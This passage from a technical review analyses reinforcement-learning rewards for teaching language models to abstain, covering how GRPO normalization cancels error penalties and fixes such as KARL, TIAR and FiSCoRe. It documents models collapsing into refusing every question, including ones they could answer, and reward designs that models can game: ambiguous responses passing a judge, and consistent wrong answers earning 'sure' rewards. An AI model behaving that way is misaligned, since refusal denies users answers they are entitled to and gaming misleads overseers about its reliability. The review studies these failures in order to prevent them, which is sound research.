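At λ = 4.5, for example, the model should answer only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right. If its chance is 70%, answering has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65, so it should abstain. But when one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong. At a 70% chance of being right, the average is +1.06, so training encourages the model to answer. The same is true of every question the model has between a 50% and 82% chance of getting right, where the penalty should have taught it to abstain.

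A penalty below 1 has the opposite problem. At λ = 0.25, the intended threshold is 20%, but a model that rarely answers would learn to decline questions it has a 40% chance of getting right.

#### How group size matters

With large groups, the threshold returns to its intended value once the model answers much more often than 1/G, even if it still declines most of the time. The push towards answering is then approximately

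$$\bigl(p-\lambda(1-p)\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{h}{p+\lambda^2(1-p)}}$$

The first factor is the expected reward for answering, so the push has the right sign. But a harsher penalty hardly changes the size of the push, because λ also appears in the denominator. Che and colleagues calculated the push for a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, using groups of 256 and an answer rate of 5%. Raising λ from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push against answering, whereas without the division it would have grown 87-fold.

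On questions with success rates between 1/2 and the intended threshold, training discourages answering when the model's answer rate is well above 1/G, where G is the group size, and encourages it when the answer rate is well below 1/G. If the model could adjust its answer rate on each of these questions separately, the rate would settle at a level roughly proportional to 1/G and would depend much less on the penalty.

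This account is less accurate for groups of eight, because an answer rate cannot be far above 1/8 and also far below 1. The advantages can instead be calculated exactly for a model that almost always answers, where the typical informative group contains seven answers and one abstention. The table compares the resulting thresholds with those for a model that rarely answers:

| λ | Intended threshold | Model almost always answers | Model rarely answers |
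|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Even an unlimited penalty would raise the threshold in the third column only to about 0.78. In a group with seven right answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −2.65, whatever the penalty for an error. Such groups are common for questions that the model usually gets right, and they outweigh the groups that contain errors. At λ = 1, the division leaves the threshold unchanged, so this distortion does not affect TruthRL's main results.

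#### Checks by enumeration and on a frozen model

Che and colleagues first checked their formulas by listing every possible mix of outcomes in a group and weighting each by its probability. For rare answers, the results matched the formula to three decimal places at penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9.

They then tested the formulas with Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They kept the language model frozen and generated and graded its answers in advance. For each question, they took the difference between the model's scores for a symbol that meant answering and one that meant abstaining. They trained only a four-parameter function that converted this difference into a probability of answering.

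The researchers tried answer rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, penalties of 1, 4 and 9, and group sizes (G) of 64 and 256. At answer rates below about 1/G, the push did not depend on the penalty in any setting tested. Quadrupling the group size lowered the answer rate at which the behaviour changed by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

These results confirm the formulas for a real model's success rates, but the experiments that trained the whole model used a method without the division. They therefore did not test the prediction that training the whole model with the division would teach it to answer questions in the 50–82% range.

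### A calculation with questions of mixed difficulty

The formulas above apply to a single question. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the average effect over many questions of different difficulty, using groups of eight. Their main task asks a model whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. When the statement does not follow, the model can say so and try to prove it by listing everything that does follow, which earns r if a checker accepts the list and nothing otherwise. The model can also falsely claim that the statement follows, which always earns b.

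The false claim takes the place of abstention in the arithmetic, since its reward is certain. Shifting and rescaling the rewards does not change standardized advantages, so this task is equivalent to one with an error penalty of

$$\lambda=\frac{b}{r-b}$$

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 such statements from a model with 3 billion parameters. Its attempted proofs succeeded 77% of the time. Without the division, the average push should switch from attempting a proof to taking the certain reward at a penalty of about 3.4, and the calculated switch was close to that value. With the division, the switch came only at r = b, which corresponds to an infinite penalty, so no finite penalty would have made the certain reward the favoured choice on average for these questions.

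Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to groups in which every attempted proof succeeds. When r is only slightly above b, the rewards in such a group are almost equal, but dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the difference and strongly pushes the model towards attempting a proof. The shift depends on how success rates vary between questions, so two training sets with the same average success rate can have different thresholds. The researchers did not train a model using this division, so this prediction is also untested.

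### Why discarding uniform groups does not help

The model learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal, so DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full.

If a model answers a question once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise abstains, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so DAPO needs to sample about 125 groups to get one it can use. Each update is about 125 times stronger but needs about 125 times as many responses. Che and colleagues prove that these effects cancel, leaving the expected push from the reward per response unchanged.

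The filter also does not restore the penalty, because most of the groups it keeps contain one answer and seven abstentions, which are the groups where the division cancels λ.

However, the filter can weaken the KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Training applies this penalty once per update, so with 125 times as many responses per update, its effect per response is 125 times smaller. The original version of DAPO has no KL penalty, so it avoids this issue.

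Che and colleagues could not compare the two methods in their frozen-model test. The model nearly always answered some questions and nearly always declined others, so uniform groups used up the resampling limit from the first step.

### Alternatives to the standard division

Two existing methods keep the penalty by leaving out the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts only the group's mean, while RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") subtracts the mean of the other responses in the group. Their advantages differ only by a constant factor, which is 8/7 for groups of eight. The table shows the advantage of one wrong answer among seven abstentions:

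| Method | Threshold when answers are rare | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/2 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| GRPO with DAPO's filter | 1/2 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO | λ/(1+λ) | −0.88 | −7.88 |
| RLOO | λ/(1+λ) | −1 | −9 |

With Dr. GRPO, the average push towards answering is

$$h(1-h)\,\frac{G-1}{G}\,\bigl(p-\lambda(1-p)\bigr)$$

The last factor is the expected reward for answering, so the threshold is correct at every answer rate and group size. In the frozen-model test, the push grew almost in proportion to the answer rate when answers were rare, as this formula predicts.

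Leaving out the division causes instability at large penalties, which led He and colleagues to scale down RLEC's rewards. They also cite research that found benefits from the division, including better convergence and more efficient use of samples. In their own experiments, leaving it out had no consistent effect on the model's ability to answer.

Leaving out the division corrects the threshold but does not guarantee that the model will learn to follow it. Che and colleagues used RLOO in their full-model experiments, and their models still began refusing questions they could answer.

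#### Adjusting abstentions after normalization

Pan and colleagues kept the division but found a related problem when they tried to reward abstention more on questions the model usually gets wrong. Changing the abstention reward also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of the other responses.

Suppose a group has one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, with λ = 1. If the reward for abstaining rises from 0 to 2/3, the advantage of the right answer falls from 2.12 to 1.54. Training then reinforces the right answer less, even though it is especially useful because the question is hard and right answers are rare.

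Their method, TIAR, calculates advantages from the usual rewards and then adds the adjustment only to the abstentions. In this example, the abstentions' advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37, while the right answer's stays at 2.12. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward directly, accuracy on AbstentionBench was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the plain ternary reward. They trained each version only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

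### What to log during training

Developers can detect these problems from data that GRPO already produces, starting with a count of how many groups contain one, two or three distinct outcomes. For groups with two outcomes, they should also count those that mix abstentions with right answers separately from those that mix abstentions with wrong ones. If groups with three outcomes are rare and training divides by the standard deviation, changing λ will probably have little effect.

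The answer rate should be logged for each question, since an average of 50% could mean that the model always answers half the questions and never answers the rest. Comparing each rate with 1/G shows where the penalty is likely to have disappeared. However, Che and colleagues calculate that a strong KL penalty combined with DAPO's filter could also hold the rate near 1/G. Repeating the run with a different KL coefficient would help distinguish the causes, because it would change the level set by the KL penalty and filter but not the level set by the division in GRPO's normalization.

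The effective penalty can be calculated from the advantages in each batch, using the two average gaps defined above. This is best done separately for each range of success rates, since easy and hard questions produce different groups. If a run with λ = 9 has an effective penalty near 1, the threshold in training is about 50% rather than the intended 90%.

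## When training collapses into refusal, and how to prevent it

Even when training applies the penalty the developer chose, a model trained in small gradient steps may not learn the threshold rule. It can instead learn to abstain on every question, including those it would almost always get right. Che and colleagues show that this collapse requires three conditions: answering everything loses points on average, the questions share parameters, and abstaining is a separate action.

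### The three conditions

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being right on each of the hardest four-fifths of its training questions and a 95% chance on each of the rest. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is 82%, so the model should answer only the easy fifth. Answering everything would earn an average of −2.36 points per question, refusing everything 0, and answering only the easy questions 0.15. The reward therefore gives the model a strong incentive to abstain more and a weak one to abstain selectively. The same holds to some degree whenever average accuracy, here 39%, is below the threshold.

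This would do no harm if the model could adjust its behaviour on each question separately. Che and colleagues prove that a model with one independent parameter per question would settle close to the threshold rule if the KL penalty is small. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that discourages answering hard questions can also discourage answering easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect in four models before reinforcement learning, on tasks with two possible verdicts and two classes of items. An update on one class moved the verdict on the other class 0.89 to 1.03 times as far as an update on the other class itself.

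The third condition is that the model can avoid the penalty by abstaining. An abstention also gives the grader no answer to check, so training provides no information about whether the model would have been right. To prevent this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and leave abstention to a rule applied afterwards.

### Why the KL penalty does not stop the collapse

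The KL penalty holds a model near its starting point, so it might seem to protect a model that starts out answering nearly everything. Let h be the probability that the model answers a question, and v = log(h/(1−h)) the log-odds, which training adjusts. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of m = p − λ(1−p). The effects of a small change in v on the expected reward and on the KL divergence are

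$$\frac{d(hm)}{dv}=h(1-h)\,m,\qquad \frac{dD_{\mathrm{KL}}}{dv}=h(1-h)\,(v-v_0)$$

where v₀ is the reference model's log-odds. Both contain the factor h(1−h), which shrinks to zero as the model stops answering. Once answers are very rare, changing the log-odds hardly changes what the model does, so it hardly changes the reward or the divergence either.

The table applies these formulas to the example above. It assumes that the model answers every question with the same probability, that the reference model answers 99% of the time, and that β is 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical:

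| Probability of answering | Average reward | Push towards refusing | KL pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.18 | 0.59 | 0.057 |
| 10% | −0.24 | 0.21 | 0.031 |
| 1% | −0.024 | 0.023 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1% | −0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |

The KL pull is weaker than the reward's push towards refusal, and the two would balance only at an answer rate below one in 10¹⁸. As the model answers less, it loses fewer points, so the average reward rises towards zero and the training chart looks like steady improvement. The collapse also slows down. When answers are rare, the answer rate falls at a rate proportional to its square, so the remaining loss shrinks roughly like 1/t after t steps.

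The KL penalty is also too small to prevent complete refusal. A model that always refuses has a KL divergence of only 4.6 from a model that answers 99% of the time. At β = 0.05, that subtracts 0.23 points, about a tenth of the loss that refusing avoids. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, fades in the same way. Standard training does not use the reversed KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses. That version would preserve some answers because it grows without limit as answers disappear.

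### Tests on models that still knew the answers

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with λ = 4.5, using questions from both TriviaQA and PopQA. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the response. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering. They trained the whole model with RLOO, which does not erase the penalty when answers are rare.

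They then tracked the model on 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers made it answer each one 256 times, it was right 94–97% of the time at every check.

As a control, they repeated each run with only the reward from the hard questions switched off. The median stayed at 1.000, so the reward from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones. By the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control was 108. Switching off the hard-question reward is not a remedy, because it also removes the incentive to decline hard questions.

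A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B did recover, but late. Before training, when this model had the option of refusing, it answered only about half of the questions it was able to answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It began answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and finished with a median probability of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65.

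The theory allows for such recoveries because easy questions still push the model slightly toward answering, and it can gradually learn to treat them differently from hard ones. How long this takes depends on how sharply the model can separate the two. In the simulations, a decision rule with no limit on its sharpness recovered after about 10,000 units of training time, while a rule with limited sharpness and a weak confidence signal still answered no questions after 10 million.

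### How far the result extends

Both models tested belong to one family, and Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The forced choice at the first token is also artificial, because most models refuse in ordinary words, often after some reasoning. That reasoning might help them tell easy questions from hard ones.

However, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw a collapse without a forced first token. They used RLOO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The model learned to abstain on every training problem. With a different objective, the same model got 21% right and abstained on 58%, which earns about 0.44 per problem. Refusing everything earns 0.40, only about 0.04 less, even though it produces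 no right answers.

The researchers saw the same collapse outside question answering. In one experiment, a small network, not a language model, had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square. When retreating earned a reward of 0.4, training with either GRPO or RLOO led the network to retreat every time. With RLOO, this happened at every reward of 0.3 or more that the researchers tried. In the game Minesweeper, a language model trained with RLOO never finished a board, though it also never hit a mine.

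Some models that meet the conditions remain selective, however. The medical model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained at λ = 5 still answered a few questions and got most of them right. A model that answered everything with the accuracy of the copy trained without a penalty would have lost about two points per question. An average loss from answering everything is therefore a warning sign of collapse but does not guarantee it.

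### The race between accuracy and refusal

Training can also change the model's accuracy. Among the answers in a group, right ones score higher than wrong ones, so a model that keeps answering tends to become more accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race between this improvement and the decline in answering. If accuracy passes the threshold while answers are still common, the reward begins to favour answering. If the model stops answering first, training has no answers left to improve.

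Their runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, show both outcomes. The model started at 70.1% accuracy, so the critical penalty, at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward, was 2.34. At 1.25 times that penalty, the model's accuracy passed the threshold early in training and it kept answering. At four times the critical penalty, the threshold was 90%, but accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and the model had stopped answering by step 80 in both.

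Most of the rise in accuracy seems to be real improvement rather than a result of the model declining the harder problems. At a quarter of the critical penalty, where the model declined almost nothing, its accuracy also rose in one of the two runs, from 71% to 79% in 40 steps.

Only runs that begin close to the threshold seem able to win the race. The table includes Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, in which a false claim earns a certain reward and so takes the place of abstaining. A run counts as a success if the model still made an honest attempt in at least 60% of cases at the end:

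| Task | Starting accuracy divided by threshold | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.94 | 1 of 1 |
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0 of 2 |
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.95 | 4 of 4 |
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.93 | 1 of 2 |
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.80 | 0 of 2 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.92 | 0 of 3 |

Jha and colleagues' medical models fit this pattern. At a threshold of 65%, only Granite collapsed. After training with a reward that gave no incentive to abstain, Granite's accuracy was 0.76 times that threshold and Qwen's was 0.93 times. The comparison is only rough because these accuracies were measured after training rather than before it.

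To test whether improvement decides the race, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the grader on the logic task with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, valid or not, at the rate the starting model would have earned the reward. In nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five of the graded runs succeeded and all nine lottery runs collapsed. This is good evidence that improvement decides the race on that task, but they did not run a lottery for abstention.

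Here too, the collapsed models kept the relevant knowledge. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the two-level model's internal activations to predict whether a statement followed from the rules. The same classifier still worked well on all ten collapsed versions of that model, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

The race may also explain why one of the logic-puzzle models of Mohamadi and colleagues recovered from near-total refusal at λ = 10, while another never recovered at λ = 20. The penalty for badly formatted or overlong responses could also have contributed. It was half the error penalty, so at λ = 20 a model that ran out of space while reasoning lost 10 points.

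### Ways to keep the model answering

One option is to start with a low threshold, so that accuracy can pass it before the model stops answering. Bottman and Oblomkov's "generous, then cut" schedule starts with a generous reward for attempts and reduces it once the model's success rate is above the new, higher threshold. For abstention, this means starting with a small λ and raising it later.

With two-level proofs, 100 training steps at a generous reward raised the success rate from 77% to 87%. The researchers then switched to a reward at which the original model would have started at 0.95 of the threshold. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, while models trained at that reward from the start fell to 6–48% before recovering. With three-level proofs, three runs that came after a generous phase ended 78–82% honest, while three runs without one ended 20–47% honest.

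Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on the logic task, not on GSM8K or their code task, and started from a single generously trained model at each level. A long period with a small penalty could also remove "I don't know" from the model's responses, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce when λ rises. On the logic task, the suppressed response did return. After the switch in the two-level run, false claims rose from none of the sampled responses to about 8% before declining again. *KARL* also splits training into two stages, with abstention second.

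Arora and colleagues change the objective instead. With c as the reward for abstaining, they maximize

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right}) + c\,\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so training keeps pushing the model to recover. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, with five instructions that asked for different degrees of caution. On problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told always to attempt an answer and 8.9% of the time under the most cautious instruction. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

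This objective departs from the threshold rule. If a fraction p of a model's attempts are right and p is below c, the objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1−c)/(1−p). With c = 0.8 and p = 0.25, the model would answer 27% of the time, whereas under the threshold rule it would always abstain. The method therefore avoids collapse partly by allowing some guesses. It still needs right answers to appear in the sampled groups, which may be why larger groups helped most at high values of c in the maze.

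### A procedure for training with a penalty

These results suggest the following steps. No one has tested them together, and the fourth rests on the logic task alone.

1. Measure the model's starting accuracy on the training questions with abstention switched off. Bottman and Oblomkov used eight responses to each of 2,000 problems. Some verdicts need checking by hand, because an automatic grader can miss right answers. Che and colleagues' grader put accuracy on the hard questions at about 23%, when it was really 30–35%.

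2. Calculate the average score for answering everything. It is positive if λ is below p/(1−p), where p is now the average accuracy. The limit is 2.34 for an accuracy of 70.1%, but only 0.64 for the mixture with an accuracy of 39%.

3. If the score is negative, lower λ or change the question mix. In the mixture of 25% and 95% questions, answering everything at λ = 4.5 breaks even only when just over 81% of the questions are easy. Some hard questions must stay, since the model also has to learn to decline. If average accuracy is far above the threshold, it may answer everything, as the GSM8K model nearly did at low penalties.

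4. Raise λ late and in stages, each time checking that the model's current accuracy is above the new threshold. A model that has improved from 70% to 80%, for instance, could move to a λ just under 4. This accuracy should again come from forced answers, because accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer can rise just because it declines more of them.

5. Track coverage on questions the model reliably answered before training, using a set kept out of training. The collapse took ten steps in Che and colleagues' runs, so the first checks should come within a few steps. They counted a collapse when the median probability of answering stayed below half its starting value at consecutive checks, which would also serve as a rule for stopping. If coverage falls while forced-answer accuracy holds, it is better to return to an earlier checkpoint with a smaller λ than to wait thousands of steps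 for a recovery that may not come.

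## Making the abstention reward depend on the question

The basic ternary reward gives "I don't know" the same value whether or not the model could have answered. Several methods vary this value to reward abstaining only when the model cannot answer a question, or when nobody can. The aim is to keep the model from abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly. Most of these methods use the responses that GRPO already samples to estimate whether the model can answer a question. *Abstain-R1* instead uses questions that have no answer.

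### The abstention trap

*KARL* calls a rapid slide into refusal early in training the "abstention trap." To find its cause, the researchers sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the groups of eight that included both abstentions and answers had no correct answers. In those groups, the basic ternary reward always encourages abstaining. When trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and 64 questions per update, Llama soon declined every question. With 128 or 256 questions per update, accuracy also fell early, but less.

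Many of these groups come from questions the model should decline. Che and colleagues say their theory of collapse explains the abstention trap, in which updates on such questions also lead the model to refuse others.

The reward in *KARL* depends on whether any response in the group is right:

| Group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 1 | −1 | −1 |
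| No right answer | – | 1 | −1 |

Wei, Yang and colleagues had tried a similar rule with labels fixed before training, and blamed its disappointing results on the labels going out of date. Here each label comes from the current model's responses. *REIN* (2026), which uses the same test, cautions that the test describes the current model's behaviour and does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

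Training has two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, so a group of responses containing only errors and abstentions provides no training signal. The other half use the new reward, which keeps some abstentions in the model's responses. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward, and the model learns to decline questions it still gets wrong.

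The researchers trained both models on Natural Questions and tested them on other questions from the same dataset. The last column gives the score per hundred questions with an error penalty of 1:

| Model | Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama | Binary | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama | Basic ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
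| Llama | *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen | Binary | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen | Basic ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen | *KARL* | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Compared with the basic ternary reward, the new method gave Llama 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which is an improvement if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 points. Qwen gave 14.4 more right answers but 19.1 more wrong ones. With λ = 1, the Qwen model trained with the basic reward therefore scored higher, even though it declined 83% of the questions.

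The results were better on three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, a set of biomedical questions and a set of multiple-choice science questions. At λ = 1, the new method outscored the basic ternary reward on all three with both models. The largest gain was for Llama on the biomedical questions, where it gave 18.7 more right answers per hundred and 5.5 more wrong ones.

*KARL* summarizes its results with a reliability score that makes the method look better than this. If T, U and F are the shares of questions that a model gets right, declines and gets wrong, the score is

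$$(1-U)(1-F)+U\,T$$

On Natural Questions, this measure gives Qwen 51.3 with the new method, 37.0 with the binary reward and 26.0 with the basic ternary reward. It ranks a model that gets 63% of the questions wrong above one that gets 5% wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) points out a more basic problem. On a test of only unanswerable questions, a model that declines all of them scores 0, while a model that guesses on half of them scores 0.25.

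### Whether the reward or the schedule helps

The new reward probably contributes less than the two-stage schedule. In a group with only two outcomes, the size of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages in standard GRPO, and *KARL*'s reward ranks the outcomes in the same order as the basic ternary reward. The two rewards therefore produce identical advantages in these groups, including the groups of errors and abstentions that cause the abstention trap. Their effects differ only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

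The experiments are consistent with this. When the researchers used the new reward throughout, without the first stage, Llama got 36.0% of questions right and 14.0% wrong, close to its results with the basic ternary reward. Adding the first stage raised the share of right answers to 42.7%. The researchers did not try the basic ternary reward with the same two stages, so the results don't show whether the new reward is needed.

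The first stage cannot rely on the binary reward alone. When the first stage used it for every question, Llama stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce, and the final model got 44.5% of the questions wrong. The training questions also need to be hard enough. After training on questions it originally got right about 90% of the time, Llama declined only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it originally got right about 10% of the time worked almost as well as training on the usual mixture.

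Having a language model judge all three outcomes caused another problem, because training then encouraged ambiguous responses that could pass as either right or uncertain. The researchers therefore searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only responses without them to the judge.

It is less clear why the basic ternary reward led to so much more refusal in *KARL* than in TruthRL. After training on CRAG, Wei, Yang and colleagues' Llama model declined only about 25% of Natural Questions without retrieval. Their models reasoned before answering and trained on a few hundred questions. The models in *KARL* gave short answers without reasoning and trained on 19,200 questions. That takes between 75 and 300 updates, depending on how many questions each update uses, compared with 20 in Pan and colleagues' rerun of TruthRL.

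The models' starting accuracy may also matter. Before training, Llama answered about 41% of Natural Questions correctly and Qwen 34%, both below the 50% threshold. On CRAG with retrieval, 53% of Llama's answers were right. Qwen started furthest below the threshold and ended up declining to answer most often, which is consistent with a race between accuracy and refusal.

### Scaling the reward with sampled accuracy

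Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, adjusts the abstention reward gradually. It estimates how hard a question is from p, the share of right answers among the responses that attempt one. With an error penalty of 1, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p. The researchers set the reward for abstaining to the difference:

$$r_{\text{abstain}} = (1-p)-p = 1-2p$$

The abstention reward is 1 if every attempt is wrong, 0 if half are right, and −1 if all are right. In practice, TIAR adds this amount to the abstentions' advantages after normalization.

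Under the basic ternary reward, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of answering correctly. This already depends on the question's difficulty, although Pan and colleagues argue that the basic reward treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR's abstention reward equals 2p − 1 when p is 1/2, so the threshold for answering is still 50%. TIAR strengthens the incentive to answer above that threshold and to abstain below it.

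Making the abstention reward depend on the question seems to have made little difference. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG and tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. They scored abstention with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer with the share of its abstentions that are justified. TIAR had a higher F1 than the basic ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time. TIAR's accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 datasets.

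Pan and colleagues also report that TIAR had the best abstention in five of six categories. This counts ties and wins with either Llama or Qwen3-8B, and TIAR did not lead in any category with both models. Llama did much worse with the adjustment at 0.3 of its full size than with the full adjustment or none. The researchers suggest that a small adjustment destabilizes training, but the result could also be due to chance because they trained each version only once.

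### Using agreement among responses

A method can also estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers agree, without checking whether they are right. An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, trains a model to follow each answer with "sure" or "unsure", and counts "unsure" as an abstention. The model answers each question ten times, and a separate language model groups the answers by meaning. If at least five responses share an answer, each of them earns a point for "sure" and nothing for "unsure". For less common answers, "unsure" earns the point.

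Suppose six responses to the World Cup question name Weghorst and four name other players. FiSCoRe rewards "sure" after "Weghorst" and "unsure" after the other names. Other methods give the whole question a single label, so they cannot make this distinction.

An and Xu add a reward for right answers. Without it, the model marked almost everything "unsure", because it could easily earn points by giving uncommon wrong answers and doubting them. It learned to abstain on nearly all questions even when it was made to answer every one.

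The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel and compared FiSCoRe with GRPO using a single measure of agreement for each question. The table shows the share of questions that the model got right without marking its answer "unsure":

| Test | Before training | One measure per question | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 35.1% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
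| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 46.4% | 52.4% |

FiSCoRe kept many more right answers, but it still gave up about two-fifths of them on Natural Questions. An and Xu also used a score that combines how well a model keeps its originally right answers and declines the questions it got wrong. On TriviaQA, FiSCoRe scored 70.8, compared with 65.0 for the single measure and 49.5 for R-Tuning. R-Tuning scored higher on ParaRel itself, at 79.0 against 74.3, so FiSCoRe's advantage was in generalizing to new datasets.

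This approach can fail when a model is consistently wrong. If eight of ten responses contain the same error, FiSCoRe rewards the model for saying "sure". The reward for right answers does not correct this, because it is the same whether the model says "sure" or "unsure". GRPO also tends to make a model's responses more alike over time, so agreement could rise without accuracy improving. An and Xu removed questions with high agreement before training, partly because such questions could make the model abstain too rarely.

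### Questions that nobody can answer

*Abstain-R1* concerns questions whose meaning is clear but which lack the information needed to answer them. One problem, for example, gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on the altered competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. About 30% of the training questions had no answer.

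On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of what is missing earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" is a false refusal that loses a point. The researchers also tried penalties of 0.5 and 0 for false refusals:

| Penalty for false refusal | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with correct explanation |
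|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced false refusals by 15.8 percentage points and raised right answers by 11.1, so the model was right on about 70% of the questions it stopped wrongly refusing. It also declined fewer unanswerable questions. Between 0.5 and 1, however, justified refusals rose while false ones fell. A simple trade-off would not predict this, and it may be due to chance. Learning to decline lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions. When the researchers left unanswerable questions out of training, the model got 67.5% of the answerable questions right but declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

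A small language model judged the explanations during training, and it was stricter than OpenAI's o4-mini. In a sample of 174 explanations for mathematics problems, it rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted and accepted only two that o4-mini rejected. At that rate, a model that always gave explanations acceptable to o4-mini would earn about 0.57 per abstention instead of 1. The strictness makes it harder for a model to earn rewards with bad explanations, but it also makes rewards rare. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples that included refusals with explanations. Without this step, the model declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but correctly explained only 8.5% of them.

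This reward does not teach a model to admit ignorance. If the model knows that a question has an answer, it should guess even when it has no idea what the answer is, because an error earns more than a refusal. Suppose it thinks a question is unanswerable with probability q, and would otherwise answer correctly with probability p. If k is the penalty for a false refusal and s is the average reward for a justified one, abstaining pays when

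$$q > \frac{p+k}{p+k+s}$$

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the model should abstain when q is above 38% for k = 0, 56% for k = 0.5 and 65% for k = 1.

### How sampling changes the threshold

In *KARL*, a single lucky guess can change what the model learns. Suppose a group contains two abstentions and six wrong answers, and then suppose one of the six had happened to be right. The table gives the advantage of each abstention:

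| Reward | No right answer | One right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ternary, λ = 1 | +1.73 | +0.71 |
| TIAR | +2.73 | +1.37 |
| *KARL* | +1.73 | −0.38 |

With the basic ternary reward and TIAR, training still encourages the abstentions after the lucky guess. *KARL*'s reward discourages them exactly as much as it discourages the five wrong answers. Lucky guesses are common. A model that is right in 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight blind guesses include at least one right answer 90% of the time.

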